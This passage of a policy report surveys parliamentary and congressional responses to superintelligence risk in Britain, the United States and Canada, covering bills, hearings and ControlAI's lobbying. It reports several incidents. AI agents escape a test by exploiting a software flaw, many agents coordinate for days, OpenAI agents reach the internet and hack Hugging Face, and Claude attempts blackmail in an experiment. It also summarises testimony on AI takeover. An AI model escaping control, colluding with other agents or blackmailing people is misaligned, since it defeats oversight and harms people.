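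- **Accelerants.** It would be an offence to pursue AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research with real autonomy, again with a maximum sentence of life.

Under the bill, deliberately improving a model's ability to hack autonomously would count as helping to develop superintelligence, however far away superintelligence was. Narayan's September statement cited tests in which the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The ban on autonomous AI research could also apply to work already under way, though companies could avoid it by having a person approve each important stage in advance. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to check its work against both rules. Lawmakers who backed a ban on a future technology might not realise that the bill could restrict a British employer immediately.

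The Home Secretary would enforce the law but could delegate this to a public body. Inspectors could enter premises, demand records and test AI systems without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that broke the rules. They could also issue an emergency direction, for up to six months at a time, to a company that had broken no rules. This emergency power resembles the kill switch, but it covers the developer's activities and systems as well as data centres. The law would not introduce licences of the kind ControlAI proposed in 2025.

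A British law couldn't stop a laboratory that did all its work in California or China. The draft therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, and to hold or help organise a ministerial meeting about it every six months. Ministers would also need a plan for how the army, police and intelligence services would respond if somebody built a superintelligence, and would have to rehearse it twice a year.

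The bill's drafting still needs work. For instance, the provision setting the fine for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which doesn't create an offence. A committee could quickly correct this if the bill reached one.

The bill probably won't become law. Bills of this sort usually serve to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. Sobel argued beforehand that the bill would force the government to face the threat. According to Stan, the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. MPs almost certainly didn't debate it that day, since Davies described a debate planned for 19 November, led by Ben Lake, as the first in the Commons chamber about regulating advanced AI. The debate that Mansfield had announced for 26 October presumably didn't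 happen either. Sobel can choose another Friday, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the parliamentary session.

### The Burnham government's answers

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. The new government has spoken about loss of control much more openly than the old one, but its policy has been slower to change.

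In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan described incidents over the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. One agent had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test, and in another incident hundreds of agents had communicated with one another for several days. The AI Security Institute had caused one of the incidents. Narayan stressed that all of them arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. But he accepted that if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it, the risk to public safety and national security could be significant. He announced £115 million for work on AI and biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents with agents, but no new legal duties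 for developers.

The government refused to support Sobel's bill, but Figueiredo (2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Narayan then wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

Goldsmith asked what talks the government was holding with other countries about regulating superintelligence. Lord Wood replied on 28 September that the UK has a "context-based regulatory approach" in which existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lloyd had used the same phrase in Hunt's debate, under the previous prime minister. Wood mentioned the institute's foreign partners but not superintelligence or a treaty.

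At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A company may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and if it copies without permission, the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner. A rich enough company could pay to remove this commercial obstacle. The government has also been trying to fix the lack of data centres, and Leong had boasted in January of zones that would provide gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

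Narayan sounded different two weeks later, in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation, which had still not appeared by early December 2026. In June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, led a further Lords debate on the case for a general AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister answering a question about AI legislation in July referred instead to a "regulation for growth Bill", which was meant to help the country benefit from AI.

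Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a statutory system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It identified ten gaps, including that officials have no legal right of access to models, companies' safety claims don't have to be independently verified, and companies face no enforceable rules on containing the systems they use internally. Closing these gaps would come close to what Tarassenko asked for in January, and would give specific content to the "binding regulation" in the campaign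 statement. However, committees can only make recommendations, which ministers are free to reject.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up several of these ideas when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. In the exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that humans had to remain in control of AI and that the country needed a new conversation about it. The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to him that companies were using AI to build their next models. It also warned that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if things carried on as they were, though it called this highly uncertain.

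He offered four principles to begin that conversation. People should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how companies manage those risks. And everyone should aim to get the most good out of AI while keeping it away from people who would misuse it. Burnham said he had drawn on the institute's advice and on conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which now wanted governments to intervene. He plans to pursue the principles through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Fairfax had asked the government in January to champion an international agreement on superintelligence. The government may now attempt one, though none of the four principles would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence.

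## How has the US Congress responded?

People worried about extinction began visiting Congress well before ControlAI began visiting Parliament. In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who had no experience of lobbying, had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers. He worked at the Center for AI Safety, where he was helping to answer a government consultation on AI accountability, and he wanted to see how policymakers would react to his ideas for licensing the most powerful systems. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus (Wasil's pen name) and hath, describes the trip in the form of a conversation.

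Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted between ten and twenty people who worked on AI governance. Hardly any had spoken to a congressional staffer. Most thought somebody should, several encouraged him, and one prominent figure told him not to go. In Washington he sent a short email to technology policy staffers, and so many replied that he doubts any other subject would have drawn the same response. ChatGPT was six months old, and offices wanted someone to explain it.

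Wasil had expected the people he met to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did. Some staffers told him they were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. People who seemed worried still rarely planned to do anything about it. They had about a hundred other priorities and were glad someone else was working on it. Around one office in ten wanted to lead on AI legislation or play a large part in somebody else's bill. Wasil thought about four of the staffers he met both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill advance, and he believes finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved.

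Looking back, he would have brought a draft bill, because many staffers asked for one, and a single printed page instead of a consultation response of more than twenty pages. He would also have said more about loss of control, which he had included in a longer list of dangers but rarely made his main point. Other people in AI policy had made him feel that directness was unwelcome. He thought some of them would lose influence if they were completely direct, but the strength of the pressure still surprised him.

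The Center for AI Policy, a separate group, took up the idea of a draft bill. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* is an interview with two of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, who had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were writing a model law.

### Staffers and members

A congressional office usually has, from most to least senior, a chief of staff, a legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. Wasil mostly met assistants and correspondents. Only two of his meetings led a staffer to introduce him to a member of Congress.

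A good meeting with a staffer can still be useful, because staffers draft bills, brief the member before hearings and decide which requests the member sees. A few sent Wasil work in progress. But staffers can't vote or question witnesses, and when one leaves for another job, the office loses what that person learned from the briefing. A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, compared with three to five for a typical British MP. This makes an American office better able to check what a campaigner tells it, but also puts more people between the campaigner and the member.

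This makes American and British briefing figures hard to compare. In Britain, lawmakers themselves attended about nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory meetings. In the United States, where ControlAI has worked since mid-2025, Miotti and colleagues reported in spring 2026 that about one staff member had briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices over five months. That is about 3 per cent of members and 17 per cent of offices. They say they don't know how often members would take meetings themselves if the team were larger. With $50 million a year, they would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to reach every member within six months if the members agreed to meet.

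In June 2026, ControlAI counted more than 100 briefings "for members of Congress and staff". This may not be an increase, because the earlier figures of 18 members and at least one person from each of 90 offices already add up to more than 100 if the two groups don't overlap. ControlAI doesn't say how many American supporters it has, so nobody can calculate a conversion rate for Congress like the one for Britain.

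The British campaign made the American one easier to start. Miotti says ControlAI began from nothing in the UK, but in the US it could tell congressional offices from the first day that dozens of British lawmakers had recognised the risk.

MIRI has been talking to elected officials for longer and has published less about it. Soares says he has met with them increasingly often since mid-2023 and that many frank conversations went well, but he gives no total. He also says the officials who agree with him can't solve the problem unless far more of their colleagues, in the US and abroad, join in. His book with Yudkowsky gave MIRI another reason to approach Washington in 2025, though members praised it only in private.

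PauseAI's volunteers have also found it hard to know what they achieved. At their 2026 conference they trained together, then met congressional staffers to ask for public statements about extinction and a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes these meetings as probably useful but hard to evaluate. The staffers asked good questions, but by García Martínez's standard that is little evidence that the meetings achieved anything.

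### The hearing of June 2025

Members of Congress were publicly raising the risk of losing control of AI before ControlAI had done much in Washington. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Most of it was about beating China, but Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who follows AI policy, called it the most serious discussion of human-level AI that Congress had ever had, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

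Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, opened by playing a film clip of what he called "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said he was working on a bill that would require human-level AI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. thezvi points out that nobody knows how to guarantee either. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, told him that publishing such research helped keep people safe. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

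Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that an AI system in effect writes its own rules and will soon be able to do its own research. He then asked which red line China must not cross. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI, replied that it was the automation of AI research. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about superintelligence but left no time for an answer. Her colleague Seth Moulton wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for AI, mainly to limit what America's adversaries might do with it.

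Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took superintelligence just as seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. He said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else.

It is hard to trace any of this to a campaigner. In thezvi's account of the hearing, nobody credits a briefing, whereas British peers thank ControlAI by name in Hansard. Moran's description of AI is close to the "grown, not built" line in ControlAI's pitch, but engineers have said much the same for years. Dunn's questions came from Anthropic's own published research. ControlAI counts speeches by British lawmakers it has briefed, and lists similar statements in Congress among the results it hopes to achieve with more funding.

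The clearest link between a campaigner and a member of Congress is an indirect one, through the 2023 statement on extinction that Wasil helped draft and Ted Lieu later signed. Wasil finished his work on the one-sentence statement before he met any staffers, and he thinks it mattered more than a hundred times as much as many other things he does.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

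The sponsors began with an incident that summer, in which over a thousand of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and hacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes one of the messages, "We should obey collective". The sponsors also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said the bill would hold the companies to those promises. The sponsors didn't mention any campaign group.

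According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would classify an AI system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

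The second test resembles the one in ControlAI's British bill. The first is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system would only have to match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in general. If it did, the summary's wording would ban a product already on sale. A company's lawyers would focus first on the word "match", although sponsors' summaries are often looser than the bills they describe.

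The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI below that level until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems from development onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means a court dissolves the company. The United States would also seek agreements with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and would use tools such as export controls.

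ControlAI wants much of this, but the pause goes beyond the superintelligence ban that ControlAI and its allies have asked for elsewhere, and it is easier for opponents to attack. A senator who would ban a machine that could overthrow the government might not want to halt an industry until an agency that doesn't exist yet has written its rules.

Sanders and Casar had not released the bill's text when they announced it, and Axios reported that it was unclear how many members would support it. They have since introduced the bill, but neither chamber has passed it, and this Congress has a month left. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasted the bill with the voluntary guidelines for companies in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on the day of the announcement.

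### The warnings of September 2026

Congress paid little attention that week. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that members who were in Washington were focused on other matters.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that people who work on AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent nearly three years at OpenAI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, says he spent four months at Anthropic, while Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, says he did six weeks of research there.

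Support from Coxon's former colleagues may have made his warning harder to dismiss as one young man's opinion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

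By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to convene a special session. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who had previously treated AI regulation as a burden on industry, went on a daytime talk show and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Moran was more careful, calling for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and saying "we need AI to flourish."

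Ruben Gallego, Kelly's fellow senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support, though some members disliked it because it could take work away from their own committees.

The people who control the timetable did much less. The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the elections, and Johnson planned to use some of that time on a bill about data centres. President Trump was asked on 10 September whether he had concerns that AI could lead to human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any." He worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind the United States. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon also rejected the warning. A headline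 twelve days later, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026), suggests that the president had not changed his mind.

One Senate bill did seem to gain from the alarm. IAPP cited a report that Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill "motivated largely" by Coxon's resignation. But Thune had told Reuters in July that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks, so the resignation can't have been the only motive. It may have made the senators hurry, but if so, the effect was brief, because POLITICO reported an impasse on 11 September and the text was still a draft in mid-November.

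### Insiders and advocates

Coxon got a public response from dozens of members in three days, while ControlAI needed five months to meet 18. This is partly because of who Coxon was. He had seen the work from inside and gave up his shares to talk about it, so nobody could easily call him ignorant or say he was paid to raise concerns. Advocates have to rely on other people for this kind of authority, which is why García Martínez starts with a list of their names.

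But Coxon also spoke at the end of a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real companies. A year earlier, the same thread might have interested only other researchers. Some of the members who responded may also have been more willing to believe him because someone had already explained the argument to them or their staff. ControlAI could check whether the 18 members it met were more likely than others to speak up in September, but outsiders can't because it hasn't published their names.

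Clark, an insider who still speaks for a company, said several useful things about the danger at the June 2025 hearing, but thezvi complained that he kept pulling back from the worst of it. When a member asked whether independent testing should be compulsory, Clark said it was too early to decide. By October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials had grown so tired of AI's leading executives that Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, summed up their message as "please shut up". That is awkward for campaigners, because the heads of the companies are among the best-known names on the list they show to lawmakers.

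Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI developments at OpenAI, resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and now runs a small research non-profit. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He guessed that there is about a 50 per cent chance they will automate it by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he compares people at such a company to a board of directors whose employees are all AIs. The board would rely on the AIs to explain what was going on as events moved faster and faster. His testimony gave senators nearly the full argument that AI could take over.

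Advocates can't schedule resignations, though, and each one is news only once. But they can go back to a congressional office a month later with the draft bill a staffer asked for.

Being an insider doesn't convince everyone either. A senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who asked Solender not to name them, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. Cautious campaigners fear this reaction, and the lawmaker would hold real power if the Democrats won a majority. This is only one person's view, but lawmakers who think the warnings are silly have little reason to say so on X during a week of alarm, so the public statements probably make Congress look more convinced than it was. The same lawmaker liked the idea of a select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn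 about AI.

### Publicity, capture and China

Stauffer, writing on a conservative legal site, asked whether the warnings were a publicity stunt, since they coincided with a push for new rules. The timing may have suited Anthropic, because such warnings can attract buyers and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value that some investors put at up to $2 trillion.

This doesn't explain Coxon very well. He left before the sale, gave up his stake and accused his employer of recklessness, which is publicity companies don't usually want before they sell shares. The question fits the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed better. Marks gave a candid answer, reported by Common Dreams, that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology. A reader can find that a poor excuse and still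 think he was sincere about the risk.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, is a more serious worry. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI said it was pushing for compulsory national safety requirements, and it backed a new Californian law on independent auditors as the governor signed it. Large companies can afford testing and audits more easily than start-ups can. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". He meant this as a reason to act, though a sceptic would want to check the details of any rules the industry supports.

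The objection is weaker against the Sanders and Casar bill, because no company would lobby for a law that could dissolve it. The pause might still suit the leading companies for a while, if they could keep selling their existing models while everyone else had to stop work on better ones.

Attempts to prevent regulatory capture can also have unintended effects. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes conditions that people involved in drafting new laws have suggested for government-licensed auditors. These include admitting only for-profit firms, excluding anyone who takes money from funders linked to AI companies, and forbidding auditors to hire people who have recently left an AI company. Some of these rules could exclude METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems are dangerous. METR had just hired two safety researchers, one from Google DeepMind and one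 from Anthropic, who spoke to NBC about their fears in September 2026.

The objection with the most support in Washington is Trump's, that slowing down would give China the lead. In a later note on his meetings, Wasil describes this as the standard American approach to any dangerous new technology, which is to build it before an enemy does, because the main danger is that the enemy gets it first. He thinks this approach fails for AI chiefly because of misalignment, meaning that an AI system may pursue goals its makers didn't intend, whichever country built it. By then, he thought that campaigners gained little by telling Washington that AI matters to national security, since everyone there already believed it, and that they needed to explain how AI differs from other dangerous technologies.

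At the 2025 hearing, Beall distinguished between two races. He wanted the United States to win the contest for money and military strength, but he thought everyone could lose the race to superintelligence. This distinction lets hawkish members support talks with China about one narrow danger without conceding anything on chips or trade. It didn't persuade Torres, who spoke afterwards and still wanted to be first. Trump's answer about extinction didn't address the race to superintelligence, in which being a year ahead of China is an advantage only if the United States can control what it builds.

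Wasil also warns campaigners, especially foreign ones, against telling American officials what would be best for humanity, because officials will judge a treaty by what it does for the United States. This advice applies directly to ControlAI, a British organisation asking for a global ban, though its national security arguments may help persuade officials. Wasil thinks Republicans could still be persuaded, noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control and that Trump has said the United States and China can solve problems together.

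### After the midterms

In September many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Joe Morelle, a New York congressman, said it should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, so voters and campaigners can now hold them to this. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, hadn't decided whether to create a select committee.

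Two weeks after the elections, ethanelasky thought Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session. There were at least half a dozen candidate bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, and only the Sanders and Casar ban went much further than the rest. Few voters follow these bills and the parties haven't taken fixed positions on them, so their wording could still change a lot. ethanelasky also urges campaigners to have a more ambitious proposal ready in case a disaster makes it possible, as the attacks of September 2001 did for the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks. ControlAI and MIRI have both written such proposals. Without a disaster, a ban would need Republican votes in the Senate to end debate, and the signature of a president who says he has no concerns about extinction.

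## Has the approach worked in Canada, Germany and elsewhere?

In Canada, ControlAI has relied on one employee, Samuel Buteau, who had never worked in policy. He held his first meeting in July 2025. In late November 2026 he reported, under the name Ishual, that he had briefed more than 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each, including over 100 MPs and over 20 senators (*You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, 2026). That is nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament's members, who number about 430. ControlAI's three British advisers had met at most a tenth of the UK's lawmakers by May 2026.

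### One employee and 135 lawmakers

Buteau met most of these people quickly. He had met 89 after about half a year, according to Miotti and colleagues, and more than 120 after just over nine months, according to ControlAI. He therefore met only about 15 new lawmakers between spring and late November. But he has given over 200 briefings in all, so he has probably spent much of his time briefing people he had already met, as ControlAI's plan requires.

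In February 2026 he briefed 34 lawmakers, which ControlAI says is more than any other non-profit's whole Canadian operation briefed that month. Miotti and colleagues also say that no corporate lobbyist held as many meetings. Canadian law requires paid lobbyists to report arranged meetings with MPs and senators in a public register, so outsiders can check such claims more easily than in Britain.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who talks to Buteau regularly, says Buteau always focuses on extinction. When a politician starts to conflate it with other worries about AI, Buteau tries to talk them out of it.

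Miotti and colleagues call Canada the best proof that their method doesn't depend on exceptional people, and that most reasonably smart and motivated recruits would get good results with some mentoring. Buteau is an odd example of this, because he had spent more than ten years in AI research and had worked directly with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. When lawmakers asked him how an AI system might escape control, he had worked on the problem himself, and his former boss was one of the most famous names on the list of worried scientists. A recent graduate with the same script but without that background might do much worse.

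ControlAI also had predecessors. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* describes how AI Governance and Safety Canada grew out of a couple of local meetups and a few dozen concerned people in 2022. The organization says it was the first civil society group in the country to do this work and is still the leading one.

### The hearings

Miotti says ControlAI's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. ControlAI's staff appeared before four committees: the Commons committees on ethics and on industry, and the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications.

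It is less clear that the hearings happened because of ControlAI. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics began its study under a motion of 17 September 2025, about two months after Buteau's first meeting. The motion covered AI in general, including its challenges and how to regulate it. Buteau may have influenced someone who voted for it, but a privacy committee would very likely have been interested in AI in 2025 anyway. The human rights committee's initial focus was even further from extinction risk. The Senate of Canada record of its first session describes a study of how AI affects human rights and economic security, with particular attention to work and marginalised groups.

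ControlAI more plausibly influenced who testified. On 26 November 2025 the ethics committee heard Malo Bourgon of MIRI alongside a data protection lawyer. Leahy and Alfour testified five days later, also alongside a lawyer. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists the January witnesses as Miotti, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, and Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project, which works with people harmed by chatbots. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also testified in the Canadian hearings, as did David Krueger, a Montreal academic who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Krueger said he had hoped other researchers had good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone had thought about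 the risk. He said that for most of his career, researchers feared they would lose their jobs if they talked about extinction.

Luc Thériault, an MP from the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, told Leahy and Alfour that their presentations were "quite compelling". He then gently raised an objection, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, saying that some people would call this alarmist because they think superintelligence is a long way off and there will be time to deal with it. García Martínez warns campaigners not to trust compliments from politicians, but six months after this one Thériault's party backed ControlAI's statement. The hearing may not have caused that decision.

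Canadian senators heard about extinction alongside other subjects. Leahy addressed the Senate's transport and communications committee by video in April 2026. The Senate paired him with Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who wanted Canada to update its laws for AI. That month, a Senate witness called for a ban on superintelligence to prevent both human extinction and the erosion of democracy. The Wire Report mentioned only the second reason in its headline, *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

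### What the Canadian statement says

ControlAI published its Canadian campaign statement in June 2026, days before the federal government released a national AI strategy. It is blunter than the British one in almost every clause:

| Subject | Canadian statement | UK statement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability | None |
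| What experts have said | AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" | Mitigating the extinction risk "should be a global priority" |
| Other kinds of AI | Many are "benign" | Specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services |
| What developers are doing | Competing to build superintelligence despite the warning | Nothing on this |
| National security | Protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority" | Superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" |
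| Request | Negotiate an international prohibition, with verification | Keep the promise of binding regulation |

Both texts mention extinction only when they report what experts think, so a Canadian supporter hasn't personally predicted it either. But the Canadian text reports the experts' view less accurately, because their 2023 statement didn't say that AI and nuclear war were equally large risks.

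Supporters do say for themselves that superintelligent AI isn't benign, though the statement's definition already implies as much.

The largest difference is in what is requested. The statement calls for the international agreement that Leahy had proposed to the ethics committee, but leaves out his further demand, recorded by the House of Commons of Canada, that the agreement also restrict precursors such as AI that improves itself. Leahy wanted public recognition of extinction risk, but the statement only reports other people's warnings. It reflects the ban he wanted in Canada only in the words "at home and abroad".

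Canadian legislators may find it easier to support a ban than regulation, even though a ban sounds like a much bigger commitment. The Canadian statement asks diplomats to negotiate and doesn't explicitly ask for any new domestic law. None of the companies leading the AI race is Canadian, whereas the British request would put legal duties on firms such as Google DeepMind. The Canadian statement also borrows the phrase "trust but verify" from Ronald Reagan, who used it about arms control with the Soviet Union, and it probably won't put conservatives off.

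### Who signed it

Demski counted 33 politicians at the launch. ControlAI's published list has only 13 names, but one of them, the Bloc MP Martin Champoux, signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election. One of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed separately. The remaining 21 Bloc MPs and the 12 names other than Champoux's add up to 33, so his signature almost certainly accounts for nearly two thirds of the launch total.

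ControlAI hasn't said whether each Bloc MP agreed or the party decided for them. A party's endorsement is more useful than those of 21 backbenchers from different parties if the question reaches the Commons, because its members will probably vote together, but it is much weaker evidence that briefings persuade individuals.

The twelve others range across the political spectrum, from the Liberal Steven Guilbeault, once a Greenpeace activist, to Arnold Viersen, a socially conservative Albertan. Four are Conservative MPs, three are Liberal MPs and four are senators. All three Liberals (Guilbeault, Jonathan Wilkinson and Judy Sgro) are former cabinet ministers. As in Britain, former ministers have signed and current ones haven't. No New Democrats or Greens appear, though Britain's Greens all signed. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent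 AI* names three more senators and lists Geoffrey Hinton among the campaign's endorsers. In Britain, Hinton had signed only the warning that ControlAI's statement cites.

By late November, according to Ishual, the total had passed 40.

### Did the blunter wording cost support?

If the total still includes 21 Bloc MPs, about 20 other lawmakers had signed by late November. Buteau had briefed at least 114 lawmakers from outside the Bloc, so roughly one in six of them may have signed. In Britain, nearly half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed signed. This suggests that some lawmakers who would accept regulation are reluctant to support a ban.

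The comparison is rough, though. Buteau may have held many of his briefings before there was a statement to sign, and ControlAI doesn't report how many Canadians it asked to sign. About four fifths of the lawmakers he met were MPs, and in Britain MPs seem harder to win over than other lawmakers. Canadian parties also control their MPs tightly.

Other differences should have helped him. More than a hundred British lawmakers had already signed a statement by the time the Canadian one appeared. The 33 Canadian names appeared together, so nobody had to be first on a public list, while in Britain García Martínez found the first ten names the hardest to get. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two scientists whose names campaigners rely on most, are also national figures in Canada (BetaKit, *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*).

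More news about AI may also have made a ban sound less strange by June 2026 than it would have in early 2025, but news alone doesn't seem to bring in many signatures. In September, warnings from inside the AI companies set off what Karadeglija (2026), in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, called a heated global debate. Even so, the Canadian list grew only from 33 in June to over 40 in late November.

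In Britain, 93 MPs and peers had supported the milder statement by May 2026, and Stan says that in September more than 70 signed the letter asking for a ban. Many of them had probably been supporters for months and had just lived through an alarming summer, so their signatures don't show how much support a ban would have attracted as a first request. Together, the results from the two countries suggest that asking for a ban reduces the number of signatures but still attracts a respectable number. The results are equally consistent with the view that the number of conversations matters more than the wording, since Buteau reached a far larger share of his parliament than ControlAI's British staff did of theirs.

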